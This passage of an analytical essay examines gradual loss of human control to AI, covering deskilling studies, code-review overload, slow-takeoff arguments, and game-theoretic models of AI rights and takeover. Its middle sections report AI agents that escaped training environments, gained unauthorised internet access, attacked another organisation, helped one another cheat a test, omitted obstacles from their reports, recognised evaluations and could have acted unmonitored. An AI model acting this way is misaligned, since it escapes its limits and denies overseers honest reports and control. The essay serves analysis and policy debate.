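The Norwegian trial does not completely contradict the Polish study. Its results are compatible with a moderate decline among experienced doctors, and three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials consistently show that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, especially very small ones. If doctors who rely on AI get worse at spotting small growths, Pedersen and colleagues would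 probably have missed that decline.

It is possible that the Polish doctors were paying less attention and had not lost any skill. A simple model suggests why. Let skill fade by a fraction d each year and let practice add p, so that

next year's skill = (1 − d) × this year's skill + p.

With d = 0.2 and p = 20, skill stays at 100. If AI halves the amount of practice, skill falls to 90 after a year and 82 after two, and settles at 50. The numbers are invented, but unless skills fade very quickly, experienced doctors should not lose a fifth of their ability in three months. Attention could lapse that fast, and might recover just as fast once the doctors knew they had no AI to help them. Lost skill would make delegation much harder to revoke than a lapse in attention would.

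*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes an experiment that could distinguish the two. Researchers would give an AI checking tool to randomly chosen teams, plant errors for them to find, and later test the teams without the tool. Some teams would also get extra training to replace the lost practice. If the training prevented the decline, lack of practice was probably the cause.

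People who are still learning have no established skill to fall back on. In a 2026 experiment summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to work with or without AI while learning something new. Those who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, although it had not made them significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to AI scored lowest, but they had chosen to do so and may have differed from the others to begin with.

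*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Again, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help. Participants also did better with AI than they later did without it, so an employer who looked only at assisted work could easily overestimate how much trainees were learning.

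However, a retrospective study of only six doctors found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats it as settled that AI improves people's immediate performance in randomised studies. Much less is known about what people learn, because the datasets with millions of users don't measure learning, and the experiments that measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

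### When work arrives faster than people can check it

People can keep all their skills and still lose control of work they have no time to examine. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year.

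The company reached its target in April 2026, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Because developers chose when to start using AI, He and colleagues cannot say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

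These percentages can mislead readers about how much reviewing people did. The table combines them with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. The figures are approximate.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commented in writing | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold because output grew much faster than human review.

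Quality did not appear to drop suddenly. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Automated review may have been good enough, or many of the earlier human reviews may have achieved little. He and colleagues caution that their measures could miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also expect the company to be an unusually favourable case for AI because it did not limit developers' spending on the tools.

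Automated checks are less useful if they share the weaknesses of the system whose work they check. Suppose an AI system misses 10 per cent of the errors in its own code, and an AI reviewer also misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors get through both. If they miss the same errors, 10 per cent do. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 per cent of the company's pull requests, so it matters a great deal how different the reviewing systems were from the ones writing the code.

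Human reviewers also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on oversight, describes experienced developers who assume that an AI agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked AI's work more carefully when the stakes were high and less carefully when short of time. That is often sensible, but some had not noticed at the time that they had stopped checking properly, and others had kept interacting with the AI without really thinking about its output. Frequent clicks and questions are therefore poor evidence that anyone is overseeing the work.

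AI can also help people review. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI's comments were valid. But AI may be least reliable for the reviewers who most need help, those working near the limits of their expertise. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that AI improves people's work in areas they know well but leads to more failures near those limits.

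### From weaker judgement to loss of control

These effects could add up to a loss of control over institutions only if they lasted and affected people whose judgement the institutions rely on. If a lonely user lets Claude write his messages, that is a problem for him but not for his town's government. The government would have a problem if its lawyers, auditors and senior managers all lost the ability to tell good advice from bad.

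The losses would also have to be widespread. A hospital whose doctors had become too dependent on AI could hire doctors from elsewhere, or send its own staff to train with them, unless every hospital had trained its doctors the same way. The experiments on learning are therefore more worrying in the long run than the Polish study, because today's trainees will be the senior staff of the 2040s. But those experiments have followed people for far too short a time to show what happens over a career.

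An institution whose staff still had excellent judgement could also lose control if events moved too fast for them to review decisions before they took effect. *AI as Strategist* (2026), which draws on experiments with AI as a strategist, describes a hypothetical in which rival AI agents make dozens of moves a day, and warns that human leaders could become helpless observers.

Finally, institutions would have to find that they would lose too much by going back. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that people who didn't use AI would fall behind, because others were using it. The company that He and colleagues studied could probably still restore the level of human review it had in early 2025. But with 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many pull requests as it had then, it would have to roughly halve its output or double its current number of reviewers. If its competitors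 did neither, its managers might decide that either change would put the company too far behind.

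## Whether societies notice the loss and correct it

The managers of an overstretched software company can slow down once they realise that much of the code is going unchecked. Widespread AI use would preserve people's ability to correct course only if whole societies did something similar. Optimists expect AI's early failures to alarm people enough to act, while pessimists expect people to miss the failures, or to notice them but wait for others to act first.

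### The case for a slow takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for the optimistic view. They compared a fast takeoff over days, weeks or months with a slow one over years or decades.

Safety researchers who work far in advance do not know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work will prove useless. In a slow takeoff they could study systems close to the advanced AI itself, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread beyond specialists. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined at least as much public support as there is for action on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Competitors would have time to catch up with the leading developer, so less would depend on any single system. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether having many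 competing developers would be better overall.

A hundredfold increase in effort matters far more than a threefold increase in its value, so their case depends mainly on concern spreading.

A later forum essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, reconstructs OpenAI's reasoning, though its two writers do not fully accept it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks.) The essay points out that regulators usually respond to technologies they have already seen, and need time to draft and approve rules. Ordinary people also learn how to benefit from AI and protect themselves by using it. On this view, time during a takeoff is more useful than time before it. Releasing a system could be safer than withholding it if withholding it would only add to the capability overhang until a rival released something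 similar.

The argument can count against pausing AI development early. One reader guessed in a comment that a six-month pause now would cost about three months later, because computer chips would keep improving in the meantime. If a month during takeoff is worth v times as much as a month now, the pause is worthwhile only if

6 > 3v, which means v < 2.

Another commenter guessed that v is about 10 for AI safety research, in which case the pause would gain 6 and lose 30. Nobody has measured v, and it could depend on what people do with the pause. For example, if a government used those six months to set up a competent regulator, every later month would be worth more.

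A third commenter objected that developers may not be able to choose a slow takeoff, since the speed of takeoff depends largely on the technology. A slow takeoff could also make people complacent, because each year that more capable systems cause no disaster gives people a plausible excuse to ignore warnings about the next ones.

### From an early failure to a lasting remedy

An early failure protects people later only if they see the harm and trace it to AI, and someone has both the power and the motive to act. The remedy must also keep working as AI systems become more capable.

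Suppose each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success. A given failure then has a 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, chance of leading to a lasting remedy. A slow transition offers several opportunities to learn, and after five independent failures the chance of at least one lasting remedy is about 93 per cent. But if people have only a 30 per cent chance of seeing the harm and a 30 per cent chance of tracing it to AI, the chance of a lasting remedy falls to about 6 per cent after one failure and 26 per cent after five.

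These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic. If a government has the same reason for inaction every time, five failures may be no more likely to prompt a correction than one.

### OpenAI's pauses

These steps were tested in 2026, when AI agents repeatedly broke out of the environments in which developers were training or evaluating them. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped.

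In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that no escape route it found was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors.

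OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to release. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

People could see these failures and trace them to AI fairly easily, because the agents had broken into other organisations' systems and OpenAI had records of what they did. But some failures may have gone unnoticed at first. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them may not have known about it. METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have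 not verified the fixes.

OpenAI had the power to act and evidently some motive, since pausing training and shelving a model are costly. It is less clear that the lessons carried over to its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, less than two months after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) summarises the company's own safety report. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles it met in its work, and in early tests it was worse at resisting users' attempts to get around its rules. It also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, which makes good test results less reassuring.

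OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. It had also built a central system, Control Room, that monitors its models' work and can stop it. So OpenAI got better at containing its models but still struggled to make them report honestly. If later models get better at recognising tests, safety will have to depend more on containment.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down without waiting for a new incident. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He argued that six weeks is substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic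 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

A voluntary delay with no incident behind it is better evidence for the optimists than an emergency pause, because a company that acts only after harm may one day act too late. But the delay is small compared with the growth in Anthropic's speed. In November METR, which had studied the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's public index had shown no such acceleration by September. If METR is right, and if Anthropic stopped all development for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before:

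2 × (52 − 6)/52 ≈ 1.8.

Anthropic delayed only one stage of training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admits this research will make up for some of the delay.

Outsiders also cannot check whether Anthropic moved the training date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and kept releasing products throughout. The writer still believes Anthropic moved the date, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

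In that prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay did not depend on such a lead, but Amodei presented it as an experiment, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

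Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock then anyway. If investors come to see caution as a sign of a well-run company, it could become a competitive advantage. Zvi is less hopeful in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that rivals sometimes copy Anthropic's good practices, but argues that Anthropic also makes them develop superintelligence faster by competing at the frontier.

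### Who can make everyone slow down

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on choices made by developers and by the societies that govern them. He wants a law because a company can pause its own training but not a rival's. Under his proposals, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except in safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

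The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that President Donald Trump and six AI companies had agreed on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* said the government was considering making the accord legally binding.

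By December the government had at least added deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. These deadlines will make it easier to see whether the companies keep their promises, but the White House statement announced no penalty for missing them.

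*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Trump has dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and says the United States cannot let China take the lead. Amodei also cites competition with authoritarian states as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. The executives most willing to slow down lack power over their rivals, and the president, who has more power, does not want to use it to slow AI down.

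This was the weakest step in 2026. The incidents were dramatic enough that companies changed what they did within weeks, but five months after the attack on Hugging Face, no US law required any of them to slow down. Five months is a short time to pass a law, so the incidents may still lead to one.

### When there is no incident

Every pause at OpenAI followed an event that someone could date and attribute. Gradual disempowerment might produce no such event, so even the first steps towards correcting it would be harder.

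In the imagined town, suppose the share of appeals against benefits decisions that succeed normally varies by about 3 percentage points from year to year. If a faulty update cut the share by 15 points overnight, the council would probably notice within months. Now suppose the automated system makes appeals slightly harder each year, so that the share falls by 1 point a year. With n years of figures, the trend stands out from the random variation, by the usual statistical standard of two standard errors, when roughly

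√(n(n² − 1)/12) > 2 × 3.

The council would need at least eight years of figures to be reasonably sure that anything had changed, and by then most of the caseworkers who could have taken over might have retired.

The council would still have to work out why. Over eight years the town's population, the benefits rules and the quality of legal advice would all have changed too. Researchers who were looking for an effect could not be sure that AI had caused the fall in Polish doctors' detection rates within three months, and a council that was not looking for one would do worse.

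The safeguards of 2026 would not help much either. Companies cut off AI systems' internet access, added monitoring and promised auditors in order to prevent unauthorised actions, but the town's benefits system does what the council authorised. An auditor could confirm that it had stayed within its task every day for eight years while residents lost their influence over the office.

### The resistance that may be missing

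People can object to something without statistical proof. Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual loss wrongly treat people as onlookers. He calls them technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as driving society and give too little weight to how society steers technology. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

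People's beliefs about AI can matter as much as its actual effects. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers who blame AI for redundancies may organise against it even if their employer was really using AI as an excuse for bad decisions. So a society could start to correct course without accurately tracing harm to AI, but it might then correct the wrong thing.

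Jedlička sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, strikes by screenwriters, and attempts to sabotage AI by feeding it corrupted data. He expects more resistance from skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers displaced in the past. He imagines the resisters facing "AI-loyalists", a bloc of entrepreneurs and the many people whose jobs depend on the AI industry. Conflict between the two groups could redirect AI development, but he does not assume that the resisters would win. A failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades.

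He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's social protections may soften job losses, the Chinese Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate, and in the United States the AI companies have great influence over lawmakers. This makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Divergence would also help people notice a slow loss, because they could compare their treatment with that of people in a country that had kept more human officials.

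Jedlička's main idea is the "social singularity", which occurs when people's expectation of a technological singularity becomes powerful enough to redirect how they develop, use or govern AI. A technological singularity is a point at which AI development becomes explosive. The social singularity could come first, and might even prevent the technological one. Protests and regulatory delays do not qualify by themselves, because they may not change AI's direction.

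Amodei's November delay is a small example of the behaviour Jedlička has in mind, because Amodei was partly anticipating what future models might do. The delay has not changed the industry's direction. Jedlička does not say how large a change would count or estimate how likely one is, so his idea is more useful for adding to the list of possible futures than for judging which are likely. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

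### What machine-breaking achieved

Jedlička argues that disruptive technology tends to provoke organised resistance, and his historical examples come from England. Textile workers known as Luddites destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. He acknowledges that the direct effects of these protests were often short-lived.

The Luddites did not stop the mechanisation of textiles. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of troops into the affected counties. After the Swing Riots, the authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the labourers who rioted achieved more than the Luddites had. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians on whom Jedlička relies, concluded that in much of the affected area threshing machines did not return on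 their former scale for years. The machines saved farmers relatively little money where labour was cheap, so farmers could give them up without being ruined.

That difference suggests that resistance can slow a technology down if adopters gain only a little from it, but is much less effective if those who refuse it go out of business. Either case could apply to AI, depending on the job. In the New York Fed's survey, many firms that did not use AI thought it unsuited to their work, and protesters might easily persuade them to keep doing without it. They would have a harder time persuading the few companies that are rebuilding their work around AI.

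British workers later won shorter hours, legal trade unions and the vote. Factories still needed them, so they could stop production by striking. Hollywood studios likewise needed writers in 2023, when striking screenwriters won limits on the use of AI. These successes are evidence that societies can correct course after a technology has spread. But they depended on people's work being needed, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change.

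Their argument suggests a reply to Jedlička. Companies and countries that hold back on AI lose ground to competitors, so resisters would have to win in many places at once. People who depend on AI for medical care or income have more to lose by switching it off. Governments could also send automated forces against protesters, whereas the authorities in 1812 relied on human soldiers.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume such forces would succeed and hardly explore what happens if they fail. The objection is fair for the early stages, when police and soldiers are still human and strikes can still do damage, but it weakens as automation advances.

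### Do visible benefits quiet the opposition?

Pew Research Center surveys of Americans give little sign that people worry less about AI when they gain from it. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52 per cent in August 2023. It was still 50 per cent in 2025, although many more people were using AI by then.

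Large changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, with some users becoming enthusiastic while others lost work. The surveys also came before the incidents of 2026, so they don't measure how people reacted to those incidents. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' pledges to slow down had alerted more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington to possible risks from AI. The pledges also unsettled some start-ups that buy AI from the two companies. Concern about AI can therefore grow at the same time as dependence on it.

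People can also worry about AI without giving anything up, but removing a particular system means losing its benefits. Most residents of the town might tell a pollster that AI has too much influence. But if a councillor proposed cancelling the contract for the benefits system, claimants would have good reason to object, because payments would again take weeks. The clinic's patients would object to losing the triage system for similar reasons.

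Personal attachment could add to this. Jedlička cites research in which children quickly bonded with robots designed for physical comfort, and expects some people to defend AI companions and carers. Others may react against systems they feel are watching or restricting them. Which response is more common will depend partly on how the systems are designed, and companies have a commercial reason to build ones people do not want to lose.

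Opposition is likely to be strongest where AI's harms fall on a particular group and its benefits go to others, as when a company replaces its translators with AI. A government could reduce that opposition by sharing the gains. This would help the translators, but it might also remove the pressure to preserve people's influence while workers still have the leverage to demand it.

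## Whether trade, law and property could protect people

To share the gains from AI, a government must be able to make whoever owns those gains hand them over. Matthew Barnett thinks people could be safe even if AI systems lawfully came to own most of the world. In his view, AI systems would do better by working and trading under the law than by fighting.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett starts with what AI systems could lose by attempting a takeover. A plot can fail, and AI systems that join it risk being destroyed or punished. People might discover the plot before it is carried out, and each new ally makes discovery more likely. War also destroys much of what the winner wanted, even when it succeeds.

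An AI system could do very well by obeying the law. If it can own property and sell its work, it can spend its wages on whatever it wants, however strange. A system that cares only about paperclips could work for a human employer and buy paperclips. A more capable system would earn more. People would not have to solve the very hard problem of giving AI systems exactly human values, as long as the systems found it worthwhile to keep their agreements.

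People start out owning almost everything. Barnett expects them to live on their capital and on welfare payments, much as retirees do. Workers could easily overpower retirees but do not rob them, and he expects AI systems to inherit that custom along with the rest of human culture. Robbing people would also weaken the property law that AI systems rely on for their own plans. And since every AI system eventually becomes obsolete, it might want a rule that protects the old.

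In terms of Carlsmith's inequality, Barnett is arguing that B, the value of the best peaceful option, is high. A high B protects people well against a system that might lose, but not against one that is sure to win.

### Why present law could lead to war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein turn the argument about trade into a formal model. The model covers AI systems that can plan and whose goals differ at least somewhat from people's. It assumes these systems are powerful enough that people cannot reliably control them, but not so powerful that they could go to war with people without serious risk to themselves.

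Today an AI system with goals of its own would be its developer's property. If it shared 40 per cent of the developer's goals, the developer would gain by replacing it with one that shared 80 per cent, and the courts and police would uphold the developer's right to do so. The replaced system would achieve none of its goals, so it would have a reason to resist. Because the state would side with the developer, the system would also have a reason to disable people in general. People who expected this would have a reason to attack the system first.

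The manuscript of Salib and Goldstein's article gives the payoffs below, with people's payoff first in each cell. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently. People could attack by deleting or retraining the system, for example.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

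If the AI system attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for people whatever the system does, and the same reasoning applies to the system. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Threats of punishment would not help, because the system already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help, since a system that obeyed people would then have something to lose. But the right takes from people whatever it gives the system. People would have to give up more than 1,000, or the system would do better by attacking. They would also have to keep more than 3,000. Otherwise they would do better to leave the system alone, and it would then attack them. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided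 attack is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that no version of the right keeps the peace if such an attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People might also withdraw the right later, and the system would know that.

### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who wrongfully harms them. They think a contract not to go to war would fail, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Property rights would let the system keep its earnings, and the right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to damage it.

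Each side gains 3 from a typical bargain in the model. A party that took the other's goods and did not pay would gain 5 if there were no courts, but only 2 once it had paid damages and legal costs, so both sides keep their word. A gain of 3 is tiny beside the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the parties can trade again the next day, whereas an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001, and the game looks like this:

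| | AI attacks | AI keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People keep trading** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade also discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with one another have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Countries that trade heavily generally fight less, though Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914. In all these cases both sides were human, and neither could expect to dispose of the other without much loss to itself.

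### Trust, patience and power

Peace is possible in the new game but not certain. Trading is best for a side that expects the other to trade, and attacking is still best for a side that expects an attack. Suppose each side believes that the other will trade with probability q, and lasting trade is worth V. Trading is then the better choice only if

Vq > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which means q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

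When V, the value of trade to each side, is 5,001, each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other won't attack. When V is 14,000, 10 per cent is enough. So trade has to be worth much more than an attack for the two sides to keep trading despite ordinary suspicion. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights early would help, because people would be giving up profits they could still take by force, which would give AI systems a reason to believe they meant it.

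The model also ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more bargains were needed, but this understates the problem. If a gain in the next round is worth only δ times as much as a gain now, endless trade is worth

3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ > 0.9994.

With one bargain a day, an AI system would have to value a gain a year away at about 80 per cent or more of the same gain today to choose trade over attack. With one bargain a year, it would have to be almost perfectly patient. Even a perfectly patient system would attack if it saw a 0.1 per cent chance each day that a new government would cancel its rights.

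It is also unclear how closely AI systems will follow this reasoning. As in the model, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no legal rights to lose. But they wanted to help one another cheat on a test, and owning property might not have changed that.

The largest gap is that trade, law and property may not protect people from an AI system that knows it can win a conflict. Filan (2025) raised this case in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, and Salib agreed that if the system would lose little enough by fighting, there would be no peaceful outcome for the law to secure. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different game, in which people either trust an AI system or shut it down first. In that game, peace is stable only if the system would be worse off fighting people who trusted it.

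Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI system used its earnings to become so strong that people could not threaten it and it gained nothing from trading with them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI system could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. It would have no general right to privacy or to copy itself. They also want people to develop defences such as an imperfect off switch, since even a moderate chance of defeat gives an AI system a reason to avoid war.

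These measures are consistent with the model, but they bring back much of the problem that rights were supposed to avoid. Inspectors would have to detect violations by AI systems that may be better than they are at law and accounting. Developers also have commercial reasons to make AI more capable, whether or not the systems try to become so.

### What people could sell

Trade protects people in this model only while they have something to offer. In a forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep a comparative advantage in producing some things, meaning that they give up less of other goods to produce them than AI systems would. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems might also trade with people just for their resources, but only until they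 had bought the ones they wanted.

Their case for human work rests on comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the taxes herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. In the same way, an AI system might hire people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better, because it had more valuable uses for its computing power.

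This argument shows that both sides can gain from some trade, but it doesn't show that people can earn enough to live on. An employer will not pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the job. Suppose AI needs c hours of computing to do a person's work for a day, and each hour is worth v in its best other use. The most an employer will pay for that day's work is then c × v.

| | Computing needed for a day's human work (c) | Value of an hour of computing (v) | Highest daily wage |
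|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 hours | $50 | $200 |
| Later | 15 minutes | $100 | $25 |

If food, housing and energy cost $40 a day, people in the second row cannot live on their wages, even though hiring them still saves AI systems computing time. Salib and Goldstein emphasise that v may rise as AI finds better uses for computing power, and they think this could make people immensely wealthy. That would happen if v rose faster than c fell. But improvements in AI also reduce c, and new chip factories would tend to reduce v.

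The cost of living matters as much as wages. Salib and Goldstein think people would be in a good position if AI were short of chips, which people do not need to survive. But they accept that if AI were short of energy, which people do need, it might do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

People whom AI systems did not hire could still work for one another, as they do now. But they would need land and energy to do so, and AI systems might outbid them for both.

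Being able to do useful work may not be enough to protect people, as it was not enough to protect horses. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and care. Unlike horses, people can own property, and the income from enough of it could pay for their upkeep even if their work could not.

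### Living on property

Suppose people own 99 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own 1 per cent. Human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and AI wealth by 10 per cent. The two are equal when

99 × 1.03^t = 1.10^t, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.03) ≈ 70 years.

By then human wealth has grown nearly eightfold. If AI wealth grows by 30 per cent a year instead, it equals human wealth after about 20 years, when human wealth has not quite doubled.

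| Growth of AI wealth | Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 70 | 7.9 times | 50% |
| 10% a year | 100 | 19 times | 12% |
| 30% a year | 20 | 1.8 times | 48% |
| 30% a year | 40 | 3.3 times | 0.9% |

People's share of wealth could shrink even if AI systems were no better at investing. If both earned 10 per cent, but people spent seven-tenths of their returns and AI systems reinvested everything, human wealth would grow by 3 per cent and AI wealth by 10. Spending on the comfortable retirement that Barnett describes would therefore shrink people's share. People could prevent this by saving more, but they would have less to live on.

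Whether a shrinking share of wealth hurts people depends on what they want to buy. Eight times the wealth buys far more medicine or entertainment if factories can make more of it, but the supply of land is nearly fixed. In the 10 per cent case, total wealth is almost 16 times as large after 70 years. If land prices rise as much as total wealth, people's eightfold wealth buys only half as much land as before. Families who own their homes can stay in them unless a tax on land values forces them to sell, but tenants don't have this protection.

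The 99 per cent is also a total for humanity, and many people own almost nothing. They could not live off what they own, so governments would have to give them property or pay them an income. Barnett's account includes welfare payments for this reason, but these are a much weaker claim than ownership, since a legislature can cut them in any year's budget.

Even people with substantial property would rely on several institutions. Courts would have to recognise their titles, and police or soldiers would have to enforce judgments against much richer AI owners. Company law would have to stop AI managers from issuing themselves so many new shares that human shareholders' stakes became worthless. Governments would have to refrain from taxing or inflating human savings away, even if AI systems paid most of the taxes and financed most election campaigns.

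Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies cannot vote but rarely face ruinous taxes, because governments want their business. They suggest that AI systems could likewise have secure property without political rights. If AI systems owned most of the world's property, people would be the ones who depended on this restraint, and it would protect them only if their business was still worth having.

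People could also lose property through bad bargains. Salib and Goldstein note that courts generally will not hold children to their contracts, because children might agree to foolish ones. Adults dealing with far more skilful negotiators might need similar protection, such as a rule that nobody could sell their last home or their last shares in an AI company. Such a rule would make people more secure but less free to use their property as they wished.

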